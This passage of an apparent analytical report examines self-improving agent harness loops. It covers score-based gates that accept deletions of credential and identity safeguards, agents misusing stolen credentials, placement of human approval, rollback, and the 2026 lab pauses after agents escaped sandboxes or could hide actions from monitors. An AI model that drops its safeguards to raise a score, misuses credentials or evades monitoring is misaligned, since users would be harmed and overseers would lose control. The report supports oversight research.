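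The paired gate protected the safeguards mainly because it accepted so few changes. It accepted a real improvement of 7.5 points in 8% of trials, compared with 96% for the greedy gate. Raising its permitted error rate from 5% to 20% increased acceptance of the improvement to 54%, but the gate then also accepted 17% of masked deletions.

In a simulation of longer AppWorld runs, the paired gate had a 21% chance of losing protection by round 64 and a 79% chance by round 200. An anytime-valid test reduced these figures to 1% and 12%, and a shrinking error budget reduced both to almost zero. But a loop using the shrinking budget would be safe partly because it would nearly stop improving. By round 64, its gate accepted a real improvement of 27.5 points only 4% of the time, down from 85% in the first round.

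### When a safeguard lowers the score

In those AppWorld loops, the safeguards had little effect on performance, so most of the deletions were accepted by chance. But some safeguards do slow an agent down, and deleting those produces a gain that any good test will confirm. When So and colleagues limited the OpsSim agent to three steps per task, it solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all its safeguards and 100% with none. Loops with the paired gate lost protection in 7 of 12 runs.

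To control how much a safeguard reduced success, the researchers allowed four steps and changed one safeguard, CONFIRM, which tells the agent to ask an entry's owner before deleting it. On some tasks the owner never replied, and the agent failed. When these failures lowered success by 0 or 3 points, none of six paired loops lost protection. One did at 8 points, all six did at 15, and four did at 32.

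A larger batch made this worse, because more data makes a gate better at detecting real gains, including the gain from dropping a check. When CONFIRM lowered the score by 15 points, loops that tested 20 tasks per round kept all six harnesses protected, while loops that tested 40 left none of them protected. A candidate without CONFIRM gains on each task where the owner stays silent, and with no losses, five gains are enough to pass the McNemar test. If 15% of tasks are like this, a batch of 20 contains three on average and has a 17% chance of containing five or more. A batch of 40 contains six on average and has a 74% chance of containing five or more.

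With 120 tasks per round, five of six loops lost protection even when CONFIRM lowered the score by only 3 points. That result is less reliable because the 120 tasks came from a pool of 60, so some were repeated. Counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances in the 120-task loops.

A proposer that writes freely rarely deletes a safeguard. When So and colleagues asked a model to make the harness cheaper to run, it trimmed the checks rather than deleting them. Across these loops, the gates accepted ten edits to safety text, seven of which relaxed a check. The ten edits raised success on unseen tasks by 7.5 points on average, so the gain the gates detected was real. One proposed rewrite told the agent to check whose account it was in only if it was unsure who owned the credential. With PROFILE as the only safeguard, this rewrite raised misuse from 38% to 63%, because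 the agent ran the check only when it already suspected a problem.

### The same harness with a weaker model

Lost safety margin does no harm until something else changes, such as the company moving the evolved harness to a cheaper model or its supplier replacing the model. In one veto loop, the gate checked every harm task and still accepted the deletion of PROFILE, AUTH and CAUTION in the first three rounds. With only VERIFY left, the harness led to misuse in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek and 57.5% with Qwen3-30B.

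Because some final versions were already unsafe with DeepSeek, So and colleagues also ran a comparison limited to the versions that were safe with it. With Qwen3-30B, the versions from the paired gate misused credentials in 0.4% of runs, compared with 30% for those from the greedy, split-half and veto gates.

Qwen3-30B's misuse of stolen credentials depended on which safeguards were left. It occurred in 2 of 200 runs when AUTH and at least one other safeguard remained, in 9 of 40 with AUTH alone, and in 89 of 200 without AUTH. The records don't suggest that the model tries stolen credentials whenever it gets stuck, since it ran out of steps in most runs with every version. It also solves only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks. DeepSeek can rely on either AUTH or VERIFY, but Qwen3-30B depends mainly on AUTH.

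The size of the effect still calls for caution because the model was weak, and few companies would deploy an agent that fails 95% of its tasks. With two stronger models, the difference between the same groups of versions was only 2.5 points, and the true difference could have been zero. The finding is a good reason for an owner to repeat the safety tests after changing the model, but it can't be used to predict how much harm a typical change would cause.

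### Two ways to keep the overlap

It is simpler to keep the safety text where the loop cannot edit it. In four free-writing loops, So and colleagues restored the original safety text in every candidate before testing it. The final versions solved 72.5% of unseen tasks on average, the highest average for any gate in the free-writing loops. Their misuse rate was 0% with DeepSeek and 1.9% with Qwen3-30B. In the three-step version of OpsSim, freezing only CONFIRM kept all six loops protected and lowered the success rate by 5 points.

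However, an agent's behaviour can still change when part of its harness is frozen. One of the four final versions had gained a new tip, outside the frozen section, that discouraged extra account checks. GEPA did worse. It kept all the credential rules word for word, but in two of its three final versions it turned the template for the notes into an instruction to log in with the saved credentials. DeepSeek still followed the rules. Qwen3-30B misused the credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one of these versions and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original harness. These numbers are small and come from only three GEPA runs, but the practical lesson for an owner is that the frozen part has to include every instruction about credentials and accounts, wherever it is in the harness.

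The other remedy is the margin-aware gate, which removes each safeguard from the candidate in turn and checks that the rest still hold. This takes 30 runs on harm tasks for each safeguard. The gate kept every loop protected, and its versions did far less harm with Qwen3-30B than those from the audit veto, for a similar amount of testing. But it also keeps safeguards that reduce success, and in three-step OpsSim it lowered success by 35 points. It also failed to catch weaker wording. In all three free-writing loops where So and colleagues tried it, the final version had a weakened VERIFY.

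An AI judge that compares the old and new text would use fewer resources, but it did badly here. It flagged 17 of GEPA's 45 rewrites of the credential rules, but only two of those had relaxed a check. It also passed the note templates that led to misuse.

All these results come from two environments, each with one kind of harm and at most a few safeguards, and usually from six loops per rule. Of the 177 predictions that So and colleagues registered in advance, 113 held and 49 failed. In several other tests, strong models avoided the harm without any written rule, and losing a safeguard matters less when the model would behave well anyway. For example, DeepSeek asked for confirmation before all 136 changes to customer records even after the researchers removed the instruction to do so. The mechanism itself is hard to dispute, because a test of present behaviour cannot measure how well a safeguard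 protects against situations that have not yet arisen.

### Changes that pass one at a time

A gate can test directly for damage by trying a change on tasks the agent already did well. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built such a gate in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*. After a failure, the agent writes itself a new rule. The gate then replays up to three past failures and up to two protected cases, which are earlier sessions where the agent did at least something well. The rule passes only if it raises the relevant measure by at least 0.05 on one of the failures and lowers no measure by 0.05 or more on any replayed case.

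Across 16 runs, the gate used replays to accept 420 rules and reject 383. Of the rejected rules, 211 had fixed the failure they were written for but damaged a protected case. A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211, which made up about a quarter of the replay decisions.

The true share could be higher, because two protected cases cover very little of what an agent does, so some accepted rules probably did damage elsewhere. It could also be lower, because agents vary from run to run and a drop of 0.05 on one measure could be chance. Tayebati and colleagues didn't repeat the replays to check. The gate also depended heavily on replay. On Terminal-Bench, where replay was not possible, the decision was based on whether the failure recurred in the next three sessions, and no rules were rejected.

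Rules that do no harm individually can still do harm in combination. In one AppWorld run, the agent scored 1.7 points above an unmodified agent in the first quarter of the tasks but 1.6 points below it in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Each rule had passed the gate or was on trial. The rules may have contradicted one another, or the agent may have had too much to read. A separate check replayed the stored cases with all the active rules in force, but it covered only captured failures and looked for drops of at least 0.05 per case, so it missed a small decline spread over many tasks. Only five runs had data detailed enough for this comparison, and three of them showed an improvement over time, so decline is worth testing for but is not the usual result.

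*HarnessX* describes a gate that rejects any candidate change that fails a task the loop had already solved. Each task gets two attempts and counts as solved if either succeeds, which hides a gradual decline. If an agent's chance of success per attempt drops from 90% to 60%, its chance of solving the task drops only from 99% to 84%.

In that experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled simulated telecom customers under a set of rules. In each of rounds 2 to 6, the loop added another reminder to the harness. The share of tasks in which the agent complied with the rules rose from 89.5% to 100% by round 4, then fell to 94.7% by round 6. In round 7, an AI reviewer inside the loop flagged that all five earlier changes were of the same kind, but approved a sixth because the earlier ones had mostly worked as predicted. Compliance fell to 80.7% as the reminders began to conflict. Compliance recovered by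 round 9, after the loop replaced the whole set of reminders.

A run with GPT-5.4 on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, fell from 73.8% in round 4 to 49.5% in round 15, where it ended. Keeping several versions of the harness, each for a different group of tasks, avoided the decline and gave a final score of 87.4%, although this was again measured on the tasks that had guided the changes.

### What people have to decide

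An owner has to choose what the loop may not edit, because a gate based on the score cannot distinguish a wasteful step from a check that is not needed today. The protected parts should include whatever the checks depend on. According to So and colleagues, the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the logging that its hallucination detector relied on. A detector that searches a log for false claims will find none if the log is missing, and a gate that uses its count will record an improvement. Some protected safeguards will turn out to be badly written or too expensive, so it must be possible to change them with a named person's approval.

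The owner also has to decide which losses count and how much. If a candidate solves ten more cleanup tasks but deletes an entry that a customer was using, someone has to put a value on that entry before a formula can determine whether the change is acceptable. To test this kind of weighting, So and colleagues reran past gate decisions with a penalty for harm subtracted from the score. In AppWorld, a heavy penalty reduced the acceptance rate for deletions that led to visible misuse from 42% to 17%. Even an infinite penalty only reduced the rate for masked deletions from 57% to 56%, because there was almost no misuse to penalise. To preserve overlapping protections, the owner has to require the overlap itself.

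The rule that a candidate may not fail any task the loop has already solved still requires a choice about how to treat chance failures. If an agent has a 95% chance of solving each of 100 such tasks, an unchanged copy will fail at least one of them 99.4% of the time. Allowing two attempts per task reduces this to 22%, but hides the kind of decline seen in HarnessX. Someone has to decide which tasks are important enough that a single failure should block a candidate, and set the gate to use the average result for the others.

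Finally, the owner has to decide when to compare the current version with the original one. A gate that only compares each candidate with its parent can miss a slow decline. Suppose each of 15 accepted changes lowers the score on held-out tasks by one point. If two versions that solve about half their tasks are each tested on 400 separate tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, which is large enough to hide a one-point loss but not a 15-point loss. The comparison should include harm tasks and use the model that the company intends to use. It makes sense to run it before promotion, after any change of model, and after a fixed number of accepted changes. The owner sets that number before the run so that nobody can use a good score as a reason to postpone the comparison.

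If the current version does worse than the original, an engineer can test the saved versions between them to find where the decline began. With 40 accepted changes and a single sharp fall, finding the round takes about six comparisons if the engineer halves the range each time. That round may not contain the whole fault. In the telecom case, the sixth reminder set off the fall because it conflicted with reminders that the gate had already accepted.

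## Where human approval belongs in the loop

An owner who has decided what the loop may not edit also has to decide when it must stop for human approval. A reviewer can weigh things that no score includes. But every stop takes time, and people who face too many start approving without looking. The owner could require approval of every action, every accepted change or every promotion, or could step in only when something looks wrong.

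### Four places to stop

Requiring human approval for every action offers some protection against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them. Henri Sirkkavaara, defending *Article 14 at runtime*, points out that these attacks subvert what the designers intended. An agent that passed every test can still read a malicious email on its first day in use, and checking the resulting action may be the last chance to prevent harm. But approving every action takes an enormous amount of labour, and even Sirkkavaara would have people decide only on the riskiest ones.

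A 2024 consensus statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Bodkin and colleagues quote, supports human approval of every accepted change. Its signatories held that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The case for such approval is strong in a loop because every later version inherits the changes the loop accepts. A person who compares the old and new text can also see a deleted safeguard that a batch of tests would probably miss. But Morris (2026) warns in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* that the reviewer becomes a bottleneck. A reviewer who checks changes one at a time can also miss a combined effect like that of the HarnessX reminders.

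Requiring human approval for every promotion relies on a sealed test environment. If the seal holds, no candidate can affect a customer before promotion, and one careful decision can replace dozens of hasty ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the company's models must pass one safety review before moving from sandboxed research to internal use and another before external release. But the seal may fail. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so a promotion decision would have come too late.

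The fourth position is management by exception. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes it in "Steps of AI Adoption" (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues summarise. At step 3, development is automated, automatic reviews and controls on the agents' inputs guard the process, and people manage only by exception. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run, Claude starts most of them, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny placed Anthropic at step 3, moving toward step 4. His steps concern software development in general, but they fit a self-improving loop well.

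Morris gives a good reason to work this way. Fixing the harness behind a faulty output improves all later outputs, whereas correcting the output itself fixes only that one. He suggests that agents could recommend harness changes and score each one for risk, cost and benefit. As confidence grows, the team could let changes with certain scores go through automatically. He expects people to end up largely outside the loop for standard work that teams do often.

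However, somebody or something has to notice the exception first. A fault that no rule or monitor covers raises no alarm, and Bodkin and colleagues object that nothing in steps 3 and 4 verifies that people understand what the agents produce. Noticing isn't always enough either. For example, OpenAI's on-call staff looked into the alert of 27 June and let the evaluation continue.

### Which steps need a person

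None of these positions suits a whole loop, because a mistake is cheap to correct at some steps and very expensive at others. A step should wait for a person if it meets any one of these criteria:

- **It is hard to reverse.** The next round can replace a bad prompt, but nobody can unsend an email.
- **It reaches outside the test environment.** A mistake there can harm people who know nothing about the loop, on systems that its owner doesn't control.
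- **It changes the means of oversight.** If an edit removes a log, every later check that uses the log gets worse, and the evidence of the mistake may disappear with it.
- **The score cannot judge it.** A test set without any impostors provides no evidence about whether an identity check is necessary.

Most edits to a prompt meet none of these and can pass automatically. Software has to sort the edits, and it must run where the loop cannot edit it. *HarnessX* divides a harness into nine parts, including context, tools, evaluation, safety controls and logging. Its loop edited all nine, and an automatic gate accepted or rejected the edits. An owner could use the same division to require a person's approval for edits to some parts.

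Sorting edits by the part they change would still miss some dangerous ones. An edit to an identity check in the prompt would probably be classed as context, along with harmless changes of wording. In HarnessX, code that runs just before a tool call may change the call's approval flag, so an edit there could turn off an approval stop that people rely on. The sorting software should also compare protected passages word for word and send doubtful cases to a person.

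### Six points for approval

Applied to a whole loop, the criteria give six points at which a named person should decide.

| Point | What the approver sees | Reasons to refuse | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | The goal, evaluator, permissions, budget and stopping rules | The tests omit a harm the agent could cause, or nobody has tried the stop control | The agent's owner, with a security specialist |
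| A change to the evaluator, logs, safeguards or permissions | Old and new text side by side, the reason for the change, and harm tests of both versions | The only argument is a higher score, or a later check would lose records it needs | Someone with no stake in the loop's score |
| Promotion | All changes since the last promotion, held-out and harm results, a fresh sample of trajectories, and open alerts | The version fails a protected task, nobody can explain a jump in score, or there is no working version to return to | The person who answers for the live service |
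| A new underlying model | New results for the whole harness, including harm tests with individual safeguards removed | Harm exceeds the agreed limit, even if the score rises | The person who answers for the live service |
| Periodic comparison with the original version | Both versions' results on the same held-out and harm tasks | The current version does worse and nobody can explain why | The agent's owner |
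| Restart after an incident | The cause, the affected versions and systems, the repair, and the results of attempts to defeat it | The cause is unknown, or only the people who made the repair have tested it | The owner, with someone from outside the team |

The approval decision before the loop starts matters most, because it determines what the automatic gates may do afterwards. The approver can authorise some kinds of change in advance, as in an FDA plan. The budget limits how far the loop can go before someone looks at it again.

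For changes to oversight itself, who approves them matters as much as the evidence. An engineer whose job is to raise the score has a reason to accept a looser evaluator, so someone else should decide.

OpenAI refused to promote a model when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that, compared with its predecessor, the model was less honest with users about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission (quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). OpenAI still hopes to train further models from the same base. A loop's owner can likewise refuse to promote a version without discarding everything that went into it, but will need new held-out tasks for the next decision because this one has used up the old ones.

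A new model should require human approval because a harness that is safe with one model can be unsafe with another, as the credential tests showed. The proposer's model matters too, since it shapes every later version. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day wait. A delay gives people time to find a model's faults before its successors inherit them, though it doesn't show that the model is safe.

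If the human reviewer refuses approval at the periodic comparison, the loop has to stop. Rejecting only the newest candidate might not reverse the decline, because the fault may lie in changes the loop accepted weeks earlier.

### A customer-service agent

An invented online shop has an agent that answers questions about deliveries, changes addresses and passes refund requests to staff. The agent handles 5,000 conversations a week, each with about eight tool calls. Every week, the shop's loop tests 70 candidates on 100 simulated conversations each, and 12 pass the paired test described earlier. The shop promotes the result every Friday.

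One of the 12 edits tells the agent to give the new delivery date before it explains a delay. This edit is approved automatically because it changes no safeguards, an engineer can restore the old wording in a minute, no customer sees the new wording before Friday, and the simulated conversations are a fair test of whether the answer helps.

Another edit drops the agent's identity check, which asks for an order number and postcode before changing an address. Six of the simulated customers couldn't find their order numbers, so the new version gains six tasks and loses none, and it passes the paired test with a p of 1.6%. Honest customers do get help more easily, but none of the simulated customers was an impostor, so the result doesn't measure the harm that the check prevents.

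The sorting software stops this edit because it deletes protected text. It shows the approver the deleted sentence, the six conversations and the fact that the tests contained no impostors. The approver should reject the edit and could ask for an easier way to confirm identity, such as texting a code to the phone number on the account.

A third candidate has done well in tests with simulated payments, and the loop requests a real tool for issuing refunds. The tool would move money outside the test environment, and the shop might not get it back. The approver needs to know the largest refund the tool allows, where the money can go, and what the agent could do by combining the tool with those it already has. If the agent could also change account details without an identity check, a thief could redirect both parcels and money.

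The head of payments might grant a narrower permission, for refunds of up to $50 and only to the card used to pay for the order. They should refuse this permission too if engineers cannot enforce those limits outside the code that the loop edits.

The table shows how many decisions each position would require in this week. The assumed times are 30 seconds for an action, an hour for an ordinary change, two hours for the tool, and four hours for a promotion. Monitors and fixed limits are also assumed to refer one live action in 1,000 to staff, who spend ten minutes on each.

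| Position | Decisions in a week | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every action, in tests and live use | 96,000 | 800 |
| Every accepted change | 12 | 13 |
| Every promotion | 1 | 4 |
| By exception only | 40 | 7 |
| The criteria above, plus exceptions | 43 | 14 |

Approving every action would take 20 full-time people, or more than eight if they checked only live use. They might still miss the lost identity check, because they would see a polite request and an ordinary address change, and would have to notice that the agent had skipped a question. Someone who reviewed each accepted change would see the deleted sentence directly, while Friday's approver would see it as one of 12 edits. Under management by exception, perhaps nobody would see it until a parcel went missing.

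The criteria don't save any time in this week. They require people to make three decisions about the loop (on the identity check, the refund tool and the promotion), and staff still handle the 40 exceptions. They would save time if the loop sped up. If it produced 120 accepted changes in the same proportions, approving all of them would take 130 hours, while following the criteria would take about 41, provided the promotion review still took only four.

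### What a rollback leaves behind

The proposer, the test runs, the promotion process and the live agent are often separate programs, so stopping the loop may leave an already promoted version talking to customers. The owner has to decide in advance which of these programs each kind of alarm should stop. Someone also has to cancel scheduled jobs, stop any other agents that the agent started, and revoke the agent's passwords and access keys, because a copied key still works after the program that copied it has ended.

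Rollback restores an earlier version of the harness, but it doesn't undo what the later version did. Suppose the edit without the identity check had gone live, and the shop discovered the problem a week later, after the agent had changed 300 addresses. An engineer could restore the old version in minutes, but the 300 new addresses would remain in the database, and some parcels might already have gone to strangers. Staff would need 50 hours to check the addresses at ten minutes each, compared with one hour to review the edit beforehand. They could identify the affected addresses only if the logs recorded which version had made each change.

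Damage can also persist in the agent's memory. If the faulty version had recorded a caller as a verified customer without checking, the restored version might read that note and skip the check too. Replacing the memory with an older copy would remove the note, but also a week of accurate notes about other customers, so somebody would have to sort the good notes from the bad.

The effects can also spread to other systems. In its September 2026 training guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to be able to trace every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, so that they can remove its effects, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. For a harness loop, that would mean tracing the faulty version's descendants, any test tasks it wrote and any scores it gave. Before restoring anything, the owner should also copy the records to storage that no agent can alter,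 since a hasty rollback can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped and restarted parts of its work several times in 2026. In July, it paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its existing evaluations had not covered. It turned those failures into new evaluations, found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in actual use, and then restored limited access. This supports requiring a repaired system to pass a test based on the incident before any restart.

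After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff then examined each workload separately to decide whether it could resume, and gave priority to safety and alignment work. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards. Restarting in stages delays less work than keeping everything stopped, and it limits the damage if the repair doesn't work.

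These measures did not prevent another incident. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. It set teams of agents to attack the repaired environment. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October without internet access.

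OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a more difficult route. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

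Anthropic's pause was different because no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will hold it back when something looks wrong. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he delayed the initial training of Anthropic's next model from November to January, and that the company will extend the delay if its safety progress falls short. A planned delay gives staff time to work without the pressure of an emergency. But "satisfied with progress" is a loose condition for restarting, and a loop's owner would do better to write down in advance which tests the system must pass.

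### Safety cases before training continues

During its September pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter condition. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal applies this idea during training, before deployment. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

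卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* gives the most detailed account of the procedure. The documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist all review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A new problem that might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

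Much of this would work for a small loop. The shop's safety case might include the claim that no candidate can reach a real customer, supported by a network diagram and a failed attempt to break out of the test environment. If an engineer later connects that environment to the live customer database, the claim is no longer true and the approval should lapse. Recording the reasons for an approval makes it easier for others to see when it has lapsed.

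The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In his commentary, thezvi welcomes the vetoes but would also give them to the board and technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold them all. He would count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. He also thinks that following the whole list would not be an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

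OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and training resumed three days later. By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. To complement them, it had signed agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will test, for example, the claim that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This is an improvement on internal review, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

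At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that all frontier companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses an agreed capability threshold. At the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the thresholds. Without an enforcer, a company that wants to continue training would decide for itself whether its safeguards are adequate.

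## Whether the person approving can judge what is approved

Human approval protects users only if the approver would refuse a bad change. In the shop example, the approver had to notice that the tests contained no impostors. Real approvers often miss far more obvious problems because of automation bias, approval fatigue or loss of skill, each of which needs a different remedy.

### Bias, fatigue and lost skill

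Automation bias can affect even a rested expert on the first case of the day. For example, an approver may agree to drop an identity check because the agent's earlier recommendations were sound. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that approvers write down their own view before they see the agent's, because people agree more readily with an answer they have already seen.

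Approval fatigue comes from repetition. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. These users may know what a dangerous command looks like and still approve one. Breaks and fewer requests should help.

Reviewers can also lose skill gradually, and a break does not restore it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their sense of what is going on, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. The remedy is practice, such as regularly doing the underlying work without AI.

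Mitchell and colleagues conclude that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, some about older kinds of automation, and on developers' own accounts. It makes a good case that the danger is real but doesn't measure how large it is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that these failures can be present long before any visible accident, so an owner cannot take a year without visible accidents as evidence that approvers are reading what they approve.

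Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat each approval as a success and train on it, the system may learn to write confident summaries that tired people accept. A self-improving loop could learn this without training if its proposer can see which changes people approved and how it described them. The owner should therefore keep approval decisions out of the score.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

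Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the requests were bad. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they engage more with a whole plan than with a single command, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

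To find out what people miss, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier rather than a person checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

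Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline looks like fatigue, though the people who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session, so fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, and more breaks would probably not have helped much.

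The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%), so in this setting, having a person check every action added almost nothing to the classifier.

Anthropic published these results in support of its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful than developers protecting their own files. Evidence from actual use also favors auto mode but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

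People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each step to watching for problems and stepping in when they notice one, so problems they don't notice go uncorrected.

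### When one company doubled its output

Approving a command takes seconds, but approving a change to a program or harness requires reading it. Software teams do this through pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues can review before they are merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

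The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for company-wide trends. Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times the earlier level. In the main estimate, AI use was associated with a smaller rise, to 1.46 times. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the effect on their output is less clear than the effect on reviewers.

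| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| All pull requests (earlier level = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People acting as reviewers (earlier level = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

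For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 by the end. The number that people commented on rose from 39 to about 65, but the number without any human comment quadrupled, from 61 to about 245. The number that no person reviewed at all rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

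Approving a change without comment isn't necessarily careless, since some changes need none. A study by He and colleagues looked for signs of harm and found that the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The study describes the share of pull requests that merged as essentially flat, but a footnote gives a fall from 91% to 85%. The share that never merged therefore rose from 9% to 15%, perhaps because reviewers refused more or because the developers who submitted them abandoned more.

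These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but poor evidence that the missing reviews were unnecessary, because a team reverses only the faults it notices. An undiscovered security hole does not change the reversal rate, and code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for years. The same is true of a harness that has lost an overlapping safeguard, as So and colleagues' credential tests showed.

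Review times are also hard to interpret. At this company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Two studies of public projects, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's. Developers may give agents easier tasks in public projects, and a long review may mean either that the reviewer read carefully or that the pull request waited in a queue.

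### What falling comment rates show

Bodkin and colleagues counted human comments on code in open-source AI projects, covering 224 organisations and more than 2,100 repositories with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

Comments per line of code could fall without anyone commenting less. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code as in early 2024. If the number of comments per contributor had stayed the same, comments per line would have fallen to about 35% of their earlier level. This is close to what Bodkin and colleagues found, although the comparison is rough because it combines a median with pooled totals. The most likely explanation is that people are giving about the same amount of attention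 to much more code.

Each line therefore receives less attention, which is concerning, but the figures do not show that reviewers catch a smaller share of faults. Repetitive code needs few comments, and an automated reviewer may already have raised the obvious ones. A reviewer can also write ten comments about variable names and still miss a deleted safeguard. Bodkin and colleagues treat these rates as a guide to where auditors should look, not as proof of poor understanding.

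The study's figures for the share of changes reviewed are less alarming. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes without traces of AI, about the same share as in early 2024. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap came from prolific accounts, since it vanished when each contributor counted equally. Among accounts that merged 300 or more pull requests in a quarter, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%, though only to about 40% in repositories active throughout the study.

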